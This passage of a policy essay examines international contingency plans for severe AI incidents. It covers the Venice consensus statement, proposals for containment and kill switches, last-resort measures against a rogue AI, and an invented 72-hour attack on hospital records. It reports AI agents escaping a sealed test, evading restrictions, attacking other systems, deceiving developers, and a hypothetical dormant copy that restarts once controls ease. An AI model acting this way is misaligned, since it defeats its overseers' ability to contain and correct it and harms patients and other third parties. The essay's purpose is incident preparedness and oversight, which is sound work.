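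The proposed remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would publish scenarios chosen by an independent panel, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but cannot improve itself. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what would prompt them to act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts, such as a developer relying on a cloud company to stop the model while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order.

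Governments could reward good plans with contracts, access to public computing power or lighter regulation. They could also make companies post bonds, which a company would lose if it failed to act as promised. These incentives matter because preparation benefits everyone while its costs fall on the company that slows down or pays for standby staff. Companies also like to keep their options open, and publishing a trigger limits those options.

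A registry could start with a few scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. Mengesha thinks a global system is unrealistic for now and proposes starting within one country or between allies, using procedures that others could adopt later. That seems sensible, but a company could easily look prepared by filing an excellent plan that it had no staff to carry out, a risk Mengesha acknowledges. Unannounced exercises would expose some of these plans.

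Governments wrote the nuclear treaties after Chernobyl and rewrote the health rules after SARS, so neither case shows that countries will agree before a disaster. Mengesha accepts that an AI agreement would have to come before one, without the decades of practice that built trust in the nuclear and health regimes. The incidents of 2026 may create some of the political pressure for an agreement, though they did far less harm than Chernobyl or SARS.

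### What AI does not have

Nuclear regulators license plants, inspect them and can demand their records, even when the operator is a private company, as TEPCO was. Most governments have no such rights over an AI developer. Neighbouring countries can also detect radiation, and foreign hospitals can diagnose a traveller with Ebola, but the theft of a developer's model weights does not itself produce anything outsiders can detect. Under a wider treaty, as with the US–China channel, governments could pass on only what companies had told them.

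AI also has no international body with the standing of the IAEA or the WHO. The OECD tracks AI incidents, and the UN has a scientific panel on AI, but neither takes emergency notices from governments around the clock. A new body could work without the power to give governments orders, which the IAEA and the WHO mostly lack too. It would need technical staff whose judgement both the US and Chinese governments respected, and a way to handle details that would help an attacker. The two nuclear treaties and the health rules allow for confidential information, but a notice about stolen model weights might reveal a weakness that other developers had not yet fixed.

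Slow reporting is a problem for only some incidents. A notice sent three days after the theft in the example would still have arrived months before the attack on the hospitals. But an agent moving through several countries' networks could do its damage before an official had finished answering the four questions. In that case, duty officers would need permission to send a warning before anyone had assessed the incident, and recipients would need instructions their ministers had already approved.

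## What a global contingency plan would contain

No group of governments appears to have published a joint plan for severe AI incidents, but scientists and policy researchers have proposed most of the parts such a plan would need.

### The Venice statement

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) came out of the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China and Western countries. The meeting was held in Venice in September 2024. The statement asks each state to develop an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its own territory, and asks these authorities to then write a global contingency plan together. In the longer term, it calls for an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe.

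A government could accept the contingency plan but reject the long-term regime. The plan mainly commits countries to cooperate after an AI incident, while the regime would stop companies from building certain models. Trump opposes global AI rules, so he would reject the regime, but he might accept the plan.

*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists 33 signers. They include Bengio, Hinton and Yao, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI also signed, as did four staff of the Safe AI Forum, which organised the meeting. Their signatures do not commit any government. Several of the same scientists had agreed on "red lines" for AI in Beijing six months earlier, so Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* slightly overstated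 the result when it called it the first consensus of its kind between East and West.

The signers want the national authorities to adopt four tools: model registration, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans.

Registration gives a government a record of which powerful models exist and who is responsible for them. IDAIS (2023) recommended it for all models above a certain level of capability, including copies and modified versions of open models. In an emergency, officials could use the register to find out who built a model, where it runs and whom to call. The register would have to include unreleased models, since an unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

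Incident reporting is the tool that governments have developed furthest, though their rules still miss many incidents.

A tripwire is a condition, set in advance, that triggers a response. The signers don't define the word, but they describe two measures that would work as tripwires. One is an early-warning threshold, a level of ability at which a model comes close to a red line such as copying itself autonomously. Above that level, a state could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before training continues. The other is an automatic check that shuts a model down when it operates outside the conditions its developer planned for. This check would have been more useful than the threshold in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed.

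Tripwires can also go out of date. One of the Beijing red lines was a model deceiving its developers, and by July 2025 an IDAIS meeting in Shanghai had concluded that some existing systems could and would undermine their creators' control. A tripwire for something that models already do would either halt much of the industry or lead people to ignore alarms.

A contingency plan covers what happens when the other tools fail. The statement has very little detail on this beyond a call for experts and authorities to establish plans and keep a list of verified practices up to date.

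The Venice meeting may have had some influence in China. Zhang and Kodama point out that TC260 released its draft emergency guide for generative AI three months after Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang signed the statement. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the meeting's conveners, said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements when making policy. But TC260 may have started its guide before the meeting, and the finished version leaves out loss of control, one of the two dangers the signers emphasised.

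### The parts of a plan

Three proposals provide most of the missing detail. Somani and colleagues wrote theirs in July 2025 for RAND, an American research organisation. In May 2026, Gruetzemacher published a paper on managing loss of control. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports on a closed session of 36 experts from 12 countries, held in London in December 2025 as part of the Athens Roundtable conference series. Its recommendations had notable support in the session, but not all participants agreed with them.

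#### A severity scale and contact points

Gruetzemacher's three classes are based on how much infrastructure responders would have to restrict, so officials can use them before they know the number of victims. Class 0 covers restrictions up to the shutdown of a single data centre. Responders should move to a higher class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would cause. The rule is sensible, but in the first hours nobody will have a good estimate of either amount of damage.

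The scale starts too high for general use, because Gruetzemacher considers only catastrophic losses of control. In the paper's example of a Class 0 incident, an agent in a data centre spreads malware through many unknown software flaws, which is already worse than the attack on Hugging Face. A shared scale would need lower levels for incidents that call for a warning but no joint action. It would also need a way to translate companies' own ratings, since Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks do not escalate risks consistently.

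Each country would need an office that other countries could call. The Future Society recommends secure channels for incidents that affect several countries. The British think tank Chatham House (2026) suggests diplomatic back-channels and networks of experts like those in cybersecurity. The expert networks would complement the diplomatic channels because an engineer could ask a foreign colleague about a strange log entry before anyone is ready to send an official notice through diplomats. The office would need staff day and night, as in the nuclear and health regimes, with someone on call who can read an AI agent's logs.

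#### Secret evidence

Chatham House notes that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI failures. The Future Society supports trusted intermediaries modelled on existing cybersecurity sharing centres. These would collect confidential reports from companies and governments and pass on the lessons without naming anyone. The session's participants also favoured protection from antitrust law, so that competitors could discuss incidents and fixes.

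Anonymous reports help people learn from past incidents but are nearly useless in an emergency, when responders need to know, for example, whose AI agent is attacking a hospital. A plan would therefore need separate rules for urgent messages. These could include the developer's name, the network addresses involved, the agent's behaviour and the best way to stop it, but leave out the model's full abilities and how it was trained. Recipients would promise to use the message only to respond to the incident. Governments could break that promise, so the sender should leave out anything that would do unacceptable harm if it leaked.

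#### Containment

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI systems can't be shut off at a single point because they run across many computers. Companies are instead building layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop AI agents and shut down the resources they use. OpenAI told Axios that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

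Gruetzemacher lists what an AI system needs to operate globally: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Shutting down each item would do roughly more harm than shutting down the one before it, so a plan could follow the same order. It would also assign the first steps in advance. The developer would stop the run, cancel the agents' passwords and keys, and preserve the logs. The cloud provider would suspend the servers, save a copy of their contents and look for related accounts. Somani and colleagues want governments to keep track of computing resources, which would make related accounts easier to find.

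Gruetzemacher recommends that an automatic breaker leave the system disconnected if the breaker fails or comes under attack. This is right for a test environment but could be dangerous for an AI system that helps run an intensive care unit, where the safe default may be to hand control to staff.

Responders would also have to prepare for dormant copies. In one of Gruetzemacher's hypothetical cases, an AI leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model when it detects that controls have eased. No one has seen this happen. The suggested precaution is to bring systems back in a limited "safe mode" while people check them, which would also catch more ordinary faults.

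#### Assistance, exercises and review

The Future Society wants international funding to help countries build the capacity to manage incidents, and wants AI institutes to agree on common procedures for containment and recovery. Gruetzemacher includes a coordinated international response among the Class 1 measures but does not describe one. The nuclear assistance treaty is a more useful guide because it sets out who directs foreign experts and who pays if their work causes damage.

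Exercises would show whether the plan works. The Future Society found that many organisations have never tested their response plans, and that some staff were trained so long ago that they no longer remember the training. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape the international response. The exercise simulated only one government. In a joint exercise, the organisers could give one country's team the developer's logs and another's the hospital reports, then measure how long the teams took to combine them.

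The Future Society wants companies to investigate their own operations as well as the model's behaviour after a real incident, and to publish what they will change. OpenAI's investigation would include the on-call staff's decision to let the run continue on 27 June. Gruetzemacher adds that governments should not judge a recovery by its speed alone. If officials restored services quickly but gave one company or ministry lasting control over them, the recovery would have created a new danger.

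### Where the proposals disagree

| Question | Somani and colleagues | Gruetzemacher | The Future Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which incidents? | General-purpose AI that human oversight fails to constrain | Catastrophic loss of control only | Serious incidents of many kinds, including misuse |
| What must companies report? | Governments should consider mandatory reports of risks and potential incidents | Not covered | Severe incidents; near misses would be voluntary |
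| Who stops the system? | Developers, with rapid and flexible measures | Automatic breakers for accidents; authorised officials for hostile systems | Developers' automatic breakers, backed by government emergency powers |
| How should countries cooperate? | Closer coordination | Essential, but not worked out | Compatible systems without identical rules |

The most important disagreement is about automatic shutdown. Gruetzemacher would reserve it mainly for accidents. Under that proposal, officials responding to a hostile system would have to approve each measure and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The Future Society recommends automatic breakers without distinguishing between accidents and hostile systems.

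The distinction is hard to apply early on, as Gruetzemacher partly acknowledges. OpenAI's agents were working to pass a test and rarely tried to deceive people, but they also cooperated, evaded restrictions and found new routes when old ones were blocked. A responder on 13 July could have called that an accident or an attack. A simpler rule would depend on how much harm a mistaken shutdown would do, with automatic shutdown for a single test or account and human approval for anything that would cut off other customers.

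The proposals also differ on detection. Somani and colleagues emphasize it and warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Gruetzemacher leaves it out, arguing that a response should still work when detection is poor. But the incidents of 2026 suggest that a response depends on detection. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the response could not begin until someone noticed what the agents had done, which took days or months.

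### Last-resort options

If an AI system had spread around the world and threatened human survival, governments might consider measures they would otherwise rule out. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It excludes local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre.

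The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Each pulse would exceed 75% of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then the computers might survive, since a metal-sided building without windows reduces the field tenfold. The pulses would probably do more damage to power grids, which people would need in order to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike.

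Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very difficult. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

| Method | Main obstacles |
|---|---|
| Make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct traffic | Many are outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act at once |
| Shut down the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly |
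| Disconnect the physical exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links |

The root servers are the most practical target, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States and the other three in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But people depend on website names much more than a capable AI would. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. None of these methods would remove the AI from the computers it already occupied, and responders would have to search for it without the internet.

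Vermeer's third option is to fight AI with specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across computers and use up the processing power a rogue system needs, while a "hunter/killer" program would look for the system and delete it. Both are speculative, and either could get out of control. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed the study, thinks such tools would be better suited to removing a contained AI than to containing one, and warns that a hunter/killer program might need as much freedom as its target.

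Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments need to coordinate beforehand and focus on preventing such a situation. The estimates are rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their precision, since a plan that required 50 nuclear explosions would be no more attractive than one that required 150. The most useful lesson for an international plan is that responders should act while they can still identify the servers involved, because every remaining option gets worse after that.

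### An invented emergency, from hour 0 to hour 72

Suppose a developer in country A is testing thousands of agents on rented servers in country B. On a Friday evening, some of them get out of the test and break into a company in country C that manages patient records for 30 hospitals. Country A's rules resemble those of the United States, B's those of Britain, and C's those of an EU member state. The table lists the events without a plan, and its last column shows what a plan could change at each point.

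| Hour | What happens | Who knows | Who may act now | What the plan would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agents leave the test and enter the records company | Nobody, though the developer's monitor logs an alert | The developer, if someone reads the alert | Automatic shutdown when agents leave a test |
| 3 | Records become unavailable and hospitals postpone operations | The hospitals, which suspect criminals | The hospitals, which can disconnect the records company and have 24 hours to report | A faster first warning, with a box for suspected AI involvement |
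| 8 | Investigators trace the traffic to B | Cyber authorities in C and B | The cloud provider; B's authority can only ask it to help | Suspension of the specific servers within an hour |
| 14 | The provider emails its customer, the developer | The provider and the developer's support desk | The provider and the developer | A night-time call from A's contact office to the developer's engineers |
| 20 | The developer recognises its agents and stops them | The developer, and A's government if the company reports it | The developer | An alert to every participating country, describing the agents' behaviour |
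| 30 | Agents resume the attack from servers in country D | C sees the traffic; D knows nothing | D's cloud provider, once someone contacts it | D can recognise the agents from the alert |
| 48 | The developer announces that it has found every copy | The developer | C's government can only accept or doubt this | Outside experts check the logs and replay the incident |
| 72 | Hospitals want to reconnect | Hospitals have only part of the evidence | The hospitals and C's health ministry | Staged reconnection and a date for a joint review |

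If the automatic shutdown failed at hour 0, the plan would save the most time between hour 8 and hour 20. The cloud provider can see which servers are sending the traffic and can suspend them without knowing whether a criminal or an AI agent is using them. If it suspended them at hour 9, the agents on those servers would stop 11 hours earlier, perhaps before any of them had reached country D. The invented timetable also optimistically assumes that the developer would quickly connect its agents with the attack. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and at that pace the hospitals would have to get their first useful information from the cloud provider.

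A quick suspension could harm an innocent customer. If the agents had hijacked a bank's servers, suspending those servers might stop payments in country B. The plan should therefore limit the first request to suspending named servers for a few hours, and protect the provider from lawsuits if it acts in good faith. Without that protection, the provider's lawyers may well tell it to wait for a court order.

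At hour 30, ministers will be under pressure to take broader action. Officials in C might ask B to switch off the whole data centre in case it holds other copies. Under Gruetzemacher's rule, they should compare the harm from the attack with the harm from the shutdown, which could include the loss of records at hospitals in B. With 30 hospitals working from paper and no evidence of further copies, B would have good reason to refuse. That could change if the agents began to interfere with medical equipment.

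C's government may also wonder whether A attacked it deliberately, so A should send the developer's name and the affected addresses as soon as it has them.

Unless the automatic shutdown worked, an international plan could do little for patients in the first few hours after the records became unavailable. Their safety would depend on backup records, staff who knew how to work without the computers, and nearby hospitals that could take urgent cases.

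### Who could host the plan

Somebody would have to keep the contact list, run the exercises and update the procedures. The existing network of national AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has the right expertise. The Future Society recommends that it develop common procedures for sharing information and containing incidents. But developers give the institutes access to their models voluntarily, and The Future Society warns that enforcement powers would undermine this relationship. China was also not a founding member, so the network would need an additional agreement to reach one of the two countries with the most leading developers.

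The United Nations could include nearly every country, which matters because the hospitals affected by an emergency may be in a country with no AI industry, but it can be slow to act. Chatham House suggests that existing or future UN bodies hold ready-made agreements that governments can activate in a crisis. The agreements would come in parts, so that governments could choose those that fit the sector and the harm involved. Governments could also support an agreement in principle before committing money or adopting it formally. This might suit a country that wants to prepare but opposes a treaty, though it could equally result in agreements that nobody has rehearsed.

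The Venice signers prefer a new international body that brings national authorities together. It would ensure that countries adopt a minimum set of measures and might later help enforce them, for instance by making market access depend on compliance. A new body could hire the right people from the start. But negotiating one could take years, and its possible enforcement role would make the United States less likely to join, even if its emergency work were uncontroversial.

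A small group of leading states could start much sooner. The United States and China have already agreed on an incident channel, though it is apparently unfinished, and Britain and the EU have technical staff to contribute. The group would cover most of the leading developers but leave out many of the likely victims. Other countries might also suspect that its members would warn one another before anyone else, as happened with the cryptography weaknesses in December.

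A combination is probably the most realistic choice. A few leading states could agree on the urgent messages and containment steps, the AI institutes could write the technical procedures, and any country could join the contact list. The UN could adopt the procedures once governments had tried them. Some participants in the Athens session doubted that global standards were achievable because countries differ in their capacities and tolerance for risk. Those differences would be less of an obstacle to a shared message format and a list of telephone numbers than to a shared law.

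### Objections

#### Governments will not share secrets

The objection is correct about some secrets. No government will describe an unreleased model's hacking abilities to a rival, and a military that lost control of its own agent might deny everything. But in the hospital scenario, country C needs to know which servers to block and how the agents behave, and it can be told both without getting access to the model. After 20 hours of attacks, C's investigators would have worked out some of this information anyway.

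Checking another country's claims is harder. The Venice signers want governments and philanthropists to fund research on verifying safety claims without exposing private information. Until such methods work, a country will have to check any warning it receives against what it can see on its own networks. A plan built around short, partly checkable messages is still worth having, though it would do little about military incidents.

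#### Emergency powers invite abuse

A government that can switch off an AI service in an emergency might treat an election or a protest as one. Under an international plan, a country could also exaggerate an incident to have a foreign competitor's service shut down. To prevent such abuses, The Future Society proposes writing the thresholds, leaders and resources into law beforehand, so that officials' actions are proportionate and open to challenge. Gruetzemacher would require approval from a more senior level for each larger step.

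These limits help only where courts and parliaments can enforce them. The plan could add some protection by leaving each shutdown decision to the country where the servers are, so that a foreign request never takes effect automatically. Participating governments could also agree to publish every shutdown request within a few weeks and to exclude requests based on what people had written or said. An authoritarian government could ignore all this at home, but many can already cut off the internet without any international plan.

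#### A response plan may excuse weak prevention

Preparing for failure could make failure seem acceptable, and the proposals give some basis for this worry. Gruetzemacher recommends making society more resilient partly because it is politically easier than slowing AI development or aligning AI with human values. A minister who wants the easier option might fund backup systems instead of regulating developers.

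Some Athens participants wanted requirements in place before any harm occurred, because some harms cannot be undone. Others thought such rules would be speculative and burdensome, and preferred to build capacity as they learned from real incidents what was needed. The report mostly supports the first view. It recommends that developers show they can respond to incidents before they deploy a high-risk system. A response plan would then be a condition of release, but it would not replace safety measures.

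Realistic exercises could also strengthen the case for prevention. A minister who has practised the 72-hour scenario will have seen how much the response depends on being able to reach a cloud provider, and Vermeer's study shows how few options remain if the agents spread too far. An untested plan is the greater danger, because it would reassure people without justification.
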